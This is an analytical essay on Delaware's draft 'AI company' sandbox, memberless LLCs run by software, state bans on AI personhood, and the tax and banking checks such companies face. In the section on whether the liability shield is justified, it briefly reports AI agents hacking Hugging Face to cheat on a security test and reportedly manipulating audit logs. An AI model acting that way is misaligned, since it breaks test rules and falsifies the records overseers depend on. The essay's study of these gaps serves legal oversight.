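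The draft also addresses a problem that Bayern left open, which is that fraud requires intent. It presumes that an agent intended its own acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. It also presumes that the company knows whatever the agent can derive from its training. For an agent built on a large language model, that could include much of what has ever been published. In *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the law firm Fasken considers it uncertain how these presumptions would work in practice.

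### The capital test and the liability shield

An AIC has to be "adequately capitalized". Under § 81-102, this means that it:

- can continue as a going concern;
- has enough capital for the business it is in;
- can pay its debts as they fall due;
- has total assets greater than its total liabilities plus a minimum capital amount;
- has cash, or securities that it can quickly turn into cash, at least equal to that minimum.

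The last two conditions are that the company's assets exceed its liabilities by more than the minimum, and that it holds at least the minimum in cash. Liabilities include contingent ones, which the company will owe only if some event occurs. The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

The member must put in enough cash at the start to meet the test and add more whenever the company would otherwise fail it. The AIC cannot pay profits to the member if it would fail the test afterwards.

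In return, § 81-303 gives the member the same limited liability as an LLC's member. Someone with a claim against an ordinary company can sometimes argue that the company was merely its owner's instrument, or that it acted as the owner's agent. The draft also rules out both arguments if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time of the act.

Even then, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The draft defines "wilful" broadly, to cover a person who should have known that the conduct was of a prohibited kind. The member is also liable if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. Finally, the member remains liable for its own conduct, so Alder could still face a claim that it carelessly chose a defective program.

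### A harm larger than the company's capital

Suppose Alder owns an AIC that stores files for businesses, and the Secretary of State has set the minimum capital at $250,000. To save money, the program deletes files it has wrongly classified as duplicates. An engineering firm loses its archive and wins a judgment for $5 million.

| | Before the deletion | After the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $900,000 | $900,000 |
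| Cash, included in the assets | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Total liabilities | $400,000 | $5.4 million |
| Assets needed to pass the test | More than $650,000 | More than $5.65 million |

If the assets sold for their full value and all the creditors shared the proceeds in proportion to their claims, each would receive about 17 cents per dollar owed. The firm would collect about $833,000 and lose nearly $4.2 million.

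The firm would then seek payment from Alder. The AIC met the two numerical conditions when the program deleted the files, but it also needed enough capital for its business. A court might doubt that net assets of $500,000 were enough for a company that held irreplaceable archives. If the court found the capital inadequate, the firm could argue that the AIC was Alder's instrument or agent, but it would still have to prove this to recover the money from Alder.

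The duty to add capital may help the firm more. Alder would have to pay in more than $4.75 million for the AIC to pass the test again, and a creditor can enforce the member's contributions on the company's behalf under § 81-403. Read literally, the duty would make Alder pay for almost the whole loss and leave the liability shield with little effect. Alder would reply that § 81-303 protects a member from the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The firm could answer that it was enforcing Alder's own debt to the AIC. The Delaware General Assembly draft does not reconcile the two provisions, so a court would have to.

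Alder might not have the money anyway. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but the draft does not require the member itself to stay that way. If Alder had only $300,000 left, the firm could collect no more than that from it, and Ruth would normally owe nothing because Alder is an LLC.

Fasken asks whether the state should require insurance or a parent company guarantee for such losses. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but does not require it.

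### Admission to the sandbox

A committee with ten voting members would decide which companies could take part. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission would also be members. The governor would appoint four of the other six members and the Secretary of State would appoint two. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide on an application, and nobody could appeal its decision to a court.

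Applicants must describe the risks to customers and outsiders, explain how they would end the test, and swear that they can shut the agent down. They can ask for exemptions from particular state laws, though the agency responsible for a law can refuse. No exemption covers criminal or consumer protection law.

An AIC could test its service only with other entities, so Ruth's company could sell storage to a clinic but not to an individual. It would have to warn the clinic that the test was temporary and that Delaware did not endorse it. It would not have to give the same warning to the clinic's patients, whose records the program would hold.

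Each test could last up to 24 months, and the sandbox would close 30 months after it opened. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. Some claimants could sue up to three years after a published notice of dissolution, which could be well after the act had expired. The draft does not specify which rules would then apply.

The state could stop an AIC much more easily than a memberless LLC. The Secretary of State, as administrator of the sandbox, could order an AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe its owner was breaking the rules or acting against public policy. A creditor could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC for good cause, such as lack of capital.

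### What happens if the owner disappears

The draft blocks Bayern's main technique. Under § 81-601(a)(3), an AIC dissolves when it has no member, with no ninety-day waiting period. Section 81-205(d)(8) prevents the operating agreement from changing this. If the draft later allowed individuals to own AICs outside the sandbox, the rule would also dissolve a company as soon as its owner died, before her family could find a successor.

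Fagan argues that a legislature that wanted to prohibit memberless LLCs would have made their dissolution mandatory. The AIC draft contains such a rule, which slightly supports Bayern's argument by showing how easily drafters can write one. But it is weak evidence of what the earlier drafters of a different statute intended.

The draft also blocks his two alternatives, at least within the AIC itself. Under § 81-201, an AIC cannot be a member of another AIC, so two AICs cannot own each other. An AIC can also have only one member, so its members cannot be a thousand strangers who can never agree.

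The draft does not clearly prevent the same arrangements in a company that owns an AIC. A Delaware LLC can own an AIC, so Ruth might try to make that LLC memberless. This reading is inferred from the draft's wording and is not settled.

Simply resigning from Alder would probably not work for her, because Delaware's LLC statute seems to require a successor. Once Alder dissolved, § 81-401(c)(2) would end its membership of the AIC, and the AIC would dissolve too. A very long waiting period in Alder's operating agreement would leave the status of both companies uncertain.

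She would do better with cross-ownership. If Alder and Birch were ordinary Delaware LLCs that owned each other, each would have a member, and Alder could also own the AIC. The ban in § 81-201 would not apply, because neither Alder nor Birch is an AIC.

Ruth could also form an LLC in Iowa, make it the sole member of Alder, and then resign from the Iowa company. The AIC's own member must be a Delaware entity, but the draft does not restrict who owns that entity. Whether a human had to remain would then depend on Iowa's statute, and Bayern's reading is much stronger under that statute than under Delaware's.

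To prevent this during the trial, the committee could ask who controlled an applicant, add its own eligibility rules and require regular reports. The AIC must also give its registered agent the name of a human who represents its member, though this person need not own or control anything. But if Ruth left Alder after the committee's approval, the AIC's certificate would still be accurate, because Alder would still be the member.

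The gap would matter more if the AIC became permanent. Spotlight Delaware reported that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the AI Commission she wanted to move the AIC from the sandbox into ordinary law if the tests went well. Legislators could largely close the gap by requiring an identified human to control the member, much as Wyoming requires a human to control a DAO.

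### Whether the shield is justified

Most of the public criticism concerns the protection for owners. In WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'*, Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, says there is "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm that AI-run companies might cause. He hopes officials would keep hazardous businesses out of the sandbox, but notes the proposal does not make this clear.

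The text supports his concern. The draft excludes only banking outright and leaves every other business up to the committee. Spotlight Delaware asked John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the draft's principal author, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He replied "fair enough" and added that he did not think a company would do that. State Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee behind the draft, says its members spent a lot of time on protecting Delaware residents.

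David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez has said the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability, but Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is companies' incentive to take part. The draft fits both descriptions because it makes the AIC liable and limits what its owner can lose. According to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, accepts that the aim may be legal certainty but expects an "overly generous liability shield" that nobody has properly justified.

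Zeberkiewicz compares the shield to that of any LLC. But human managers have their own reasons to be careful, since they can lose their jobs, reputations or freedom. As Fasken points out, an AI manager faces none of these consequences. The draft relies on the owner to be careful instead, but weakens the owner's reasons to be careful by limiting the owner's risk. The capital requirement makes up for this only if the minimum is high enough for the business.

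State Representative Frank Burns thinks the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models. He also points out that much of the drafting came before AI companies' security breaches became public (Delaware Public Media, *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). In July 2026, for example, a group of AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face to try to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

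Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, replies that those incidents involved technical sandboxes, which are sealed computer environments, while Delaware is proposing a legal one. The distinction is correct, but the legal sandbox also depends on technical controls. An owner must be able to shut the agent down, and the state would judge the agent's conduct largely from records that the agent produces. Fasken notes that AI agents have reportedly manipulated audit logs.

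Griffith says a lawyer would review the logs, and Fasken says the agent would have to check each planned action against built-in limits. The draft of 2 June requires the owner to keep the records for two years after the test, but it doesn't require the lawyer's review or the agent's checks. Those safeguards would have to come from the committee's rules or a later draft.

### Who would use it, and who would benefit

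Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban would fail, and that without an accountable American form this business will "migrate offshore" and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. They offer no evidence that any business has moved for this reason. They also recall Nay's earlier argument that several states do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. If he was right, their claim is less convincing, because an operator who wanted to avoid supervision could stay in Delaware and form an ordinary LLC.

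It is also uncertain how many companies want an AIC. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna has decided on stock and prices and hired staff since April 2026. The experiment supports Callahan's view that AI agents are already doing business, but it also supports Hoffman's, since nobody needed a new type of company to open the shop. The AIC's main attraction is its extra protection for owners, and a company that did not value this would have little reason to accept the committee's supervision. Similarly, few blockchain organisations chose Wyoming's special form when they could use an ordinary LLC.

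Some of the proposal's supporters have a financial interest in it. Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which builds legal rules into AI systems and leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for businesses to use AICs. If each AIC needed software to check that its agent obeyed the law, a company like Norm Ai could sell it. Delaware Public Media found that the state paid Norm Ai, under its legal name Nomos AI Inc., $10,000 for consulting in September 2026. Nay is not on the subcommittee that prepared the draft, and Griffith says its work was separate from the Secretary of State's. Callahan and another member of the subcommittee, Allan Kyle, are partners in an AI consulting business.

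Delaware would also benefit. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state's revenues. In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Meyer replied, "On it!" This is a reason to look for evidence from people who would not profit from the bill, though it does not refute the argument for a named owner.

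That evidence may be hard to get. Under the draft, Delaware's freedom of information law would not cover records that companies submit to the sandbox's officials. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but outsiders could not examine most of the material behind it.

### Congress and the draft's progress

On 26 October 2026, Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Comer was concerned that it could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions". WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that he also warned of regulatory capture, in which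 hidden interests use a state's AI rules to keep out competitors. He asked for documents going back to January 2025, including internal AI chat logs, by 9 November.

Meyer noted that Comer, a Kentucky congressman, had written to him days before an election, and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. He had earlier defended the sandbox as a confined space with "some loose regulation" and human control. Burns shares some of Comer's concerns but fears that a federal takeover of corporate law could destroy Delaware's business of registering companies.

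The proposal was still a draft in November 2026, and nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. Griffith said in late October that the AI Commission had questions about it and had not yet sent it to the governor or the legislature. Legislators return in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, three-fifths of the members of each house would have to vote for it.

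## The case for forbidding it, and what a ban would have to say

While Delaware considers companies managed by AI agents, other states have passed laws to stop AI systems from becoming legal persons. Supporters of these laws fear that people would use machines to avoid paying for harm. Critics of companies run by AI add that nobody could punish a company with no human behind it, and that it could collect wealth forever. These are serious reasons to restrict a company like Ruth's, but the laws passed so far concern the status of AI and barely address company law.

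### Avoiding liability

If a machine were a legal person, an injured customer might have a claim only against the machine, which might own nothing. Thaddeus Claggett, the Republican sponsor of an Ohio bill to prohibit AI personhood, told News From The States that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Representative Cody Maynard, who filed a similar bill in Oklahoma in January 2026, gave the example of a company that blames a car crash on its self-driving software (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026).

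Something similar has happened without AI. A group of states created the International Tin Council as a legal entity and used it to try to corner the world tin market. It borrowed money and could not repay it when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors could not sue it in the English courts, so they tried to make the member states pay. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found no rule that made the states liable. Creditors could sue a memberless LLC, but if it had no money, they would face the same difficulty in making anyone else pay.

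Judges can sometimes "pierce the veil", disregarding a company's separate existence and making its owners pay its debts. In 1985 the American scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel compared this to lightning, "rare, severe, and unprincipled". Veil piercing also requires an owner. Ruth's company has none, so the only person a customer could sue is Ruth, for her own negligence, perhaps years after she left.

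A plaintiff would also recover little from an ordinary one-person LLC with $500 in the bank, and legislatures tolerate such companies. Capital requirements or compulsory insurance could reduce the problem for both kinds of company. The liability argument therefore supports imposing conditions on memberless companies at least as well as it supports banning them.

California has dealt with part of the problem without defining who is a person. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 316 in October 2025, according to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, but can still dispute causation and foreseeability. If the storage program destroyed a Californian customer's files,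 Ruth could not argue that the program had acted by itself, but she could argue that she could not have foreseen what it would do. The law would not help the customer if Ruth had died without any assets.

### Punishment and wealth

A fine on an ordinary company ultimately costs its owners money, but a memberless LLC has no owners. In the law firm Paul, Weiss' June 2026 podcast *The Personhood Predicament*, Scott Caravello asks whether people would be satisfied if the AI agent responsible were shut down and replaced.

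Arbel and colleagues argue that the law might still deter an AI agent with goals of its own by threatening to take its assets. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary against these laws, makes the same argument and adds that the agent would not need to be conscious. It also accepts that nobody yet knows whether legal penalties would influence an AI system. The argument clearly fails for simple software, such as the script for setting storage prices that is all Bayern's technique needs, because such software has no plans that a fine could disrupt.

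The argument about wealth is more speculative. Human owners spend their profits, and when they die their heirs divide what is left. A memberless LLC never has to pay anything out. If it earned 5 per cent a year above inflation, $1 million would grow to more than $130 million in a century. Few businesses do that well for so long, and taxes and lawsuits would reduce the total. Foundations can also keep wealth indefinitely, but they have human trustees.

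According to Paul, Weiss, the historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that legal status for companies run by AI could give AI a "master key" to financial, economic and political systems. He was responding to Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who had proposed "non-human corporations" with limited liability. AI Frontiers also considers AI's accumulation of wealth and power a real risk, but says a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate both without legal status.

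A different case against personhood starts from what AI is. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, an American research group, argues that treating AI as a tool is more defensible than treating it as something like an animal, and that the ordinary law of defective products should apply to it. Bayern could accept nearly all of this, because his scheme also treats the program as a tool, used by the LLC.

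### What states have enacted

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022, and *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces its history. Representative Tammy Nichols was mainly concerned about legal rights for animals and nature, and her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". That wording could have covered humans, who are animals, and corporations, which are arguably inanimate objects, so she introduced a replacement within a week.

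The final text, section 5-346 of the Idaho Code, provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". A second sentence preserves the status of any "legal or business entity" that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022.

Utah followed in 2024. Section 63G-32-102 of its code bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, and the same section covers lakes, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The sponsor, Walt Brooks, said his bill identified personhood with being human. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, which draws on legislative records and conversations with state representatives, argues that lawmakers were using genetics to decide who counts as a person. Corporations, which Utah law already treats as persons, would fail that test. The Nonhuman Rights Project,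 an animal rights group, challenged the law in court in January 2025.

According to Liebman, North Dakota does not ban AI personhood, though it is often counted as a state that does, including by AI Frontiers. The original version of its 2023 bill would have denied personhood to AI and even to corporations, but legislators removed the prohibition before passing it. The enacted law only gives a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code. Liebman's description is more reliable because he cites the enacted text.

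Tennessee's law, the newest, became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. It excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The version the General Assembly first considered also kept corporations, firms, companies and associations within the definition. The Tennessee House Republicans' announcement of the bill, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), mentioned companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, which a definition of "person" does not directly forbid.

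### Why denying AI personhood does not reach an LLC

In Bayern's scheme, the LLC is the legal person, so a statute declaring that the program is not a person would not affect the company's property, contracts or right to sue.

In Reyes's retelling, Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that buys back its own shares, dismisses its employees and hands its management to computers. Dan-Cohen thought its legal status would hardly change. It could still enforce its contracts and property rights, and would still have to perform its obligations.

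An opponent of Ruth's company could try to use the Idaho law by arguing that a company consisting only of a program is a way of granting personhood to AI. The sentence protecting business entities makes this difficult. The more natural reading is that it protects the kinds of entity that Idaho recognised, which included LLCs, rather than only the companies that already existed in July 2022. Even on the narrower reading, a company formed after that date would need the protection only if it were itself an AI system or an inanimate object, and a court that called companies inanimate objects would put every Idaho company formed since then in doubt.

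Utah's ban on "recognizing" personhood in AI gives an opponent a slightly stronger argument, because a judge who enforced the storage company's contracts might seem to be recognising the program indirectly. But the judge would only have to recognise the company's personhood.

Some lawyers see a conflict between banning AI personhood and recognizing the personhood of corporations operated through AI. Liebman notes that Linda Halsey argued in 2024 that Idaho should repeal its ban for this reason. The policies conflict more than the rules do, because a judge could apply both statutes without contradiction. On the Paul, Weiss podcast, Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, suggests that AI might obtain legal personhood "by a derivation" if it were a corporation's only asset and only means of acting. AI Frontiers also observes that the laws do not address whether non-persons can run corporations.

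### Ohio's attempt to go further

Claggett's bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would regulate companies as well as AI systems. Under section 1357.04, an AI system could not fill an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and any such appointment would be void.

Ruth's operating agreement would avoid calling the program a manager, but an Ohio court could still find that it was serving in a "similar role", in the bill's words. The bill would then cancel the appointment without dissolving the company or providing a replacement. With no members left to choose a human manager, the company might continue to own property that nobody had authority to manage.

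Section 1357.05 would prevent the law from recognising AI systems as able to own or control property. It would attribute assets associated with an AI system to "the person responsible" for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill's definition of a person includes legal entities. Ruth developed the program, but the LLC now operates it, so the clause could give the money either to Ruth or to the company that already has it. The bill contains no rule for choosing between them.

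The bill would also make an AI system's owner or user responsible for the harm it causes, and the owner can be a company. To hold that company's parent or a "key stakeholder" liable, a claimant would have to show deliberate undercapitalisation, a corporate structure that hid or deflected liability, or direct control combined with an attempt to avoid liability. Ruth might argue that she ceased to be a stakeholder when she resigned.

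None of this is law. The Ohio House of Representatives lists committee hearings on *House Bill 469* in October and November 2025. In June 2026 the bill was still in committee, and Paul, Weiss called it "seemingly dead". Missouri's HB 1769, according to a summary from the state's House of Representatives, contains almost the same restrictions on company office and property. Wisconsin's AB 959, which would have denied AI systems any legal rights or responsibilities, did not pass. AI Frontiers counts broadly similar bills in 12 states since 2022.

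### Five possible rules

A legislature that wanted to forbid AI-controlled companies could choose among several rules. The table shows whether each would stop the arrangements described earlier. The passive owner is Colin, the only member of an LLC, who could overrule the program but never does. The last rule has two rows because its effect depends on whether it covers the title of manager or the work a manager does.

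| Rule | Stops a memberless LLC? | Stops cross-ownership? | Stops veto gates? | Stops a passive human owner? | Ordinary businesses it would also catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot be a legal person | No | No | No | No | None |
| Every company must have a member | Yes | No | No | No | Unused shelf companies; companies whose only owner has died, unless there is a grace period |
| Every chain of ownership must end in a human | Yes | Yes | No, if the members are human | No | Companies owned by charities, universities or governments |
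| A human must hold the power to manage | Yes, unless it appoints a human with that power | Yes, with the same exception | Only if the rule requires a power that someone could realistically use | No | Few that use automation; possibly firms with joint control |
| AI may not hold the title of manager | No | No | No | No | Few |
| AI may not do a manager's work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the program makes the decisions | Many, including automated trading and pricing |

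A ban could require every company to have a member. Delaware's draft imposes this rule on AICs. A state could settle the dispute between Bayern and Scherer by applying the rule to all LLCs and not letting operating agreements change it. But Alder and Birch would comply, because each has a member.

**A ban could require every chain of ownership to end with a human.** This would catch Alder and Birch, whose ownership runs in a circle, but the rule would need careful drafting. Suppose Ruth gives Colin 1 per cent of Alder, Birch owns the other 99 per cent, and Alder owns all of Birch. A rule that required only one chain to reach a human would allow this.

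A rule based on shares of profit would be even easier to satisfy. If both companies paid out everything they received, Colin would get 1 per cent of Alder's profits directly. The other 99 per cent would pass through Birch back to Alder, which would pay him 1 per cent of that, and so on. His total share, *x*, satisfies *x* = 0.01 + 0.99*x*, so *x* = 1. On paper he would be entitled to all the profits, even though Birch could outvote him by 99 to 1. The rule would therefore have to require every chain of ownership to end in a human, or be based on votes instead of profits.

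The ban would also apply to businesses that have nothing to do with AI, such as a publishing company owned by a university that has no human owners itself. A legislature would probably exempt bodies like the university, and Ruth could then look for an exempt body to own her company. To prevent that, the exemption would have to cover only bodies governed by humans.

A ban could require every company, whoever owns it, to have a human with the power to manage it and overrule its software. Most automated businesses would meet this requirement. A bakery could let software order its flour, and a fund could let software trade all day, as long as a person had the authority to stop it. Wyoming's 2022 rule for DAOs is of this kind.

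Veto gates make the rule harder to write. If the rule allows a large group to hold the power jointly, Ruth's thousand strangers arguably have it, although 990 of them would have to agree. If it requires that one person be able to act alone, it would also forbid an ordinary firm whose two equal partners have to agree on every major decision. A legislature could allow joint control but let a court intervene when the required majority was practically impossible to reach. Unusual but honest companies would then face some uncertainty.

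If a ban on AI managers covered only the title, Ruth could avoid it by writing the program's authority into the operating agreement. If it covered the work of managing, it could affect a large part of the economy. Ohio's definition of AI includes systems that use "rules-based logic" to simulate problem solving, which might cover fairly ordinary business software. A landlord's program that sets rents, for example, does something a manager used to do. A court would have to decide how many such decisions a program could make before it was serving as a manager. If the test were whether a human could overrule the program, the ban would become a rule about whether humans had the power to manage the company.

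### The British director rule

Section 155 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have a human director, which is close to the fourth rule. If a company has none, the government can order it to appoint one, and failing to obey is an offence.

Suppose Ruth forms a British storage company, gives all its shares to Alder, and pays Colin to be the only director. The company complies with section 155. Colin must exercise independent judgement, so he would normally breach his duty by approving whatever the program decided. But the act excuses a director who acts as the company's constitution authorises, and Ruth could try to write a constitution that authorises Colin to follow the program's decisions. Colin would still owe a duty of reasonable care.

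He owes these duties to the company, however, and its only shareholder follows the program, so there may be nobody to complain until the company becomes insolvent and a liquidator examines his conduct. The rule therefore gives the authorities a human to question, prosecute or disqualify, but it does not ensure that this human makes the decisions. It has also had little effect on ordinary automation, because a director can use as much software as she likes if she remains responsible for the result.

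### Allowing AI managers only in private firms

A compromise would allow AI managers in some firms and forbid them in others. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, Robert Rhee, a law professor at the University of Florida, proposes letting AI systems manage private firms that are not corporations. He means future systems with self-awareness and general intelligence, and he would first make them legal persons, which the Idaho and Utah laws rule out.

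Rhee bases the distinction on existing law, which he reads as requiring human managers only in corporations. He also argues that corporations have always mattered more and can do more harm to society. His conditions cover federal registration and reporting, enough capital to justify limited liability, and rules for removing AI managers.

The compromise would rule out LoPucki's experiment with a corporation without a board if an AI system were in charge, but it would leave the LLC available. Legal form is also only a rough guide to danger, because a private LLC can be larger than many corporations. The rules on removal would matter more for Ruth's company. They would have little effect unless they let someone outside the program remove it, because a memberless LLC has no owner who could.

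### What the text would need

A workable ban would probably require that a human have the power to manage the company, and prevent operating agreements from overriding that power. It would need to define the power as the legal ability to stop the program, change the company's instructions and close the business. It would also need a grace period after a death or resignation, so that a family would not lose its company because the owner had died.

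The law would have to specify what happens when the period ends. As Ohio's bill shows, cancelling a program's authority may leave a company with property and no one in charge. A legislature could order dissolution and let a court appoint someone to wind up the company. It could also let any interested party apply, as Wyoming does for DAOs.

Finally, the ban would have to deal with companies from other states. Ohio's bill refers to "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity", which is broad enough to include an LLC formed in Iowa. But an Ohio judge might treat who runs that company as an internal matter governed by Iowa law. A state could instead make human control a condition of doing business there, within the US Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate commerce.

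## What registries, tax offices and banks require

Even where no ban applies, a company needs more than a valid operating agreement to do business. The storage service must have someone to receive its court papers, it must file taxes, and if its customers pay in dollars, it needs a bank account. Each of these means dealing with an office or firm that expects a human to be involved, though not always as an owner.

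The table follows Ruth's company on the assumption that she forms it in Delaware and later resigns.

| Stage | Which human is needed? | Is there a check after Ruth leaves? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of formation | A signatory, who need not be an owner | No |
| Registered agent | A contact who can receive messages | The company must keep the contact's details up to date |
| Federal tax number | A person who owns or controls the company | The company must report a change within 60 days |
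| Bank account | Any large owners, and a person in control | When the bank updates its records |
| Annual report | None in Delaware; in some states, a member or manager | Each time a report is due |
| Lawsuit | A lawyer | Only if there is a case |

### The state filing

The state does not check who is behind a new LLC. OtoCo, a company that forms LLCs online, says in *How we condensed speed of formation to seconds instead of hours* that someone could form an American company with Mickey Mouse as its first member, though this would not be very useful. Identity checks come later, for example when the company applies for a bank account. OtoCo sells quick registrations, but its description fits Delaware's statute, which does not require the certificate of formation to name an owner.

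The registered agent requirement is no greater an obstacle. Ohio's rule, which the guide site TRUiC reproduces, allows the agent to be a state resident or a company, as Delaware's does.

According to GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission in July 2025 that AI agents might raise money or buy companies, but that the "human touches" in the state's rules would probably stop them from forming an LLC. She also asked whether the state should allow it, and said officials had "way more questions than any kind of answer".

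An AI system probably cannot be a company's founder, because the statute's list of persons does not mention software. But a program can fill in the form for a human who has authority to sign it. Once the state has accepted the certificate, the only remaining human roles are a contact and an agent, and neither has to control anything.

### The federal tax number

An employer identification number (EIN) is a nine-digit number that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, assigns to a business. Most banks and brokers want one before they open an account, as JD Supra's *IRS Updates Instructions to Application* explains.

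Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025), an applicant must name a "responsible party", who must be a natural person unless the applicant is a government body. This person ultimately owns or controls the company and must be able, "as a practical matter", to direct it and decide what happens to its money. The applicant must normally give this person's social security number or individual taxpayer identification number.

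Under the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees*, someone who is entitled to a company's property but has no authority to manage it, such as a child beneficiary, does not qualify as the responsible party. Neither does a nominee, which the IRS defines as someone with limited authority to act while the company is being set up and little or no control over its assets. A founder may use a nominee for the state filing but must identify the real responsible party before applying for an employer identification number.

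Ruth qualifies while she is the sole member, so she can obtain the number truthfully. Once she resigns, the company has 60 days to report a new responsible party, and nobody fits the definition. The program controls the company but is not a natural person, and a human it paid only to sign would not have the required control. The company would probably keep using its number, since the IRS relies on companies to report such changes themselves, but it would be violating a federal rule from the sixty-first day.

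Cross-ownership does not help, because Birch is not a natural person and cannot be Alder's responsible party. According to Foster Garvey's *The IRS Continues Taking Measures to Enhance Security* (2019), the IRS has accepted only individuals as responsible parties since 13 May 2019. Before then, a company could name another entity, so this obstacle did not exist when Bayern first described the memberless LLC in 2014.

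The rule is about control, however, so a company with no owner might still satisfy it. A corporation usually names its principal officer, who may own none of it, and IRS staff guidance also lists the principal officer among the people an LLC can name. If Ruth's company had no members but employed a human chief executive with real authority over its money, that person could probably be the responsible party. But that executive could also overrule the program or divert the funds, which is the risk a founder who wanted an independent program was trying to remove. A company that no human controls, which is the version of Bayern's idea that worries LoPucki, cannot truthfully name a responsible party.

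The tax categories also fit these companies badly. Applicants must state how many members an LLC has. By default, the IRS ignores a domestic LLC with one member and taxes the owner on its income, while a domestic LLC with two or more members is taxed as a partnership. Neither default covers an LLC with no members. The single-member rule would be circular for Alder and Birch, because Alder's income would belong on Birch's tax return and Birch's on Alder's. An LLC can choose to be taxed as a corporation instead, and a careful founder would presumably make that choice before leaving.

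LoPucki predicts that a program would copy itself into company after company. The IRS limit of one tax number per responsible party per day would slow such a program but not stop it. Delaware may register a company within an hour, but one human can obtain tax numbers for at most 365 companies in an ordinary year.

### The bank account

Banks ask for more information than filing offices do. For an LLC account, Chase requires a document that lists the current members or managers, such as the operating agreement, meeting minutes or an annual report. It also collects information about every owner of 10 per cent or more of the company.

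Such lists stem from a federal rule on customer due diligence, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued in 2016 and banks had to follow from 2018. When opening an account for a company, a bank had to identify each individual who owned 25 per cent or more of it and one individual with significant responsibility for controlling or managing it. Many widely held companies have no owner with a stake that large, but every company had to name someone in control.

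A memberless LLC would therefore have the same problem at the bank as at the IRS. There is an accepted way to report having no owners, but none to report having no human manager. A founder who opened the account before resigning would have given correct answers at the time. The 2016 rule did not make banks repeat their checks on fixed dates, but they had to monitor accounts and update customer information according to risk. If Ruth were still the only authorised signatory, her resignation would also leave nobody with authority to deal with the bank.

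So a memberless company could end up with a working bank account that no human controlled, at least for a time. But the bank would be relying on outdated information, and it could freeze or close the account. This would leave the company in a much weaker position than Ruth's company has under Iowa's LLC statute, where opponents would need a court or a state official to end it.

### Annual reports and lawsuits

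Delaware LLCs pay a yearly tax but file no annual report, so the state would not routinely learn that Ruth has gone. In other states the report may list the current members or managers, so Chase accepts it as evidence of who they are. Where a state requires those names, a memberless company with no human manager could not complete the form honestly, and under the uniform act the secretary of state could dissolve the company for failing to file. Choosing a different state would solve this problem more easily than it would solve the ones at the IRS and the bank.

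The US Supreme Court said in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993) that a corporation can appear in federal court only through licensed counsel, and federal courts apply the same rule to LLCs. Bayern's suggestion of a lawyer on retainer would appear to meet this requirement without making the lawyer an owner or controller of the company.

Deciding who instructs the lawyer is harder. Under the American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct, a lawyer for an organisation acts through the people authorised to speak for it, and Ruth's company has no such people. A cautious lawyer might refuse to settle a case on the program's order alone, because the settlement might not bind the company if a judge later held that the order was not an act of the company.

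### What the company can own without a bank

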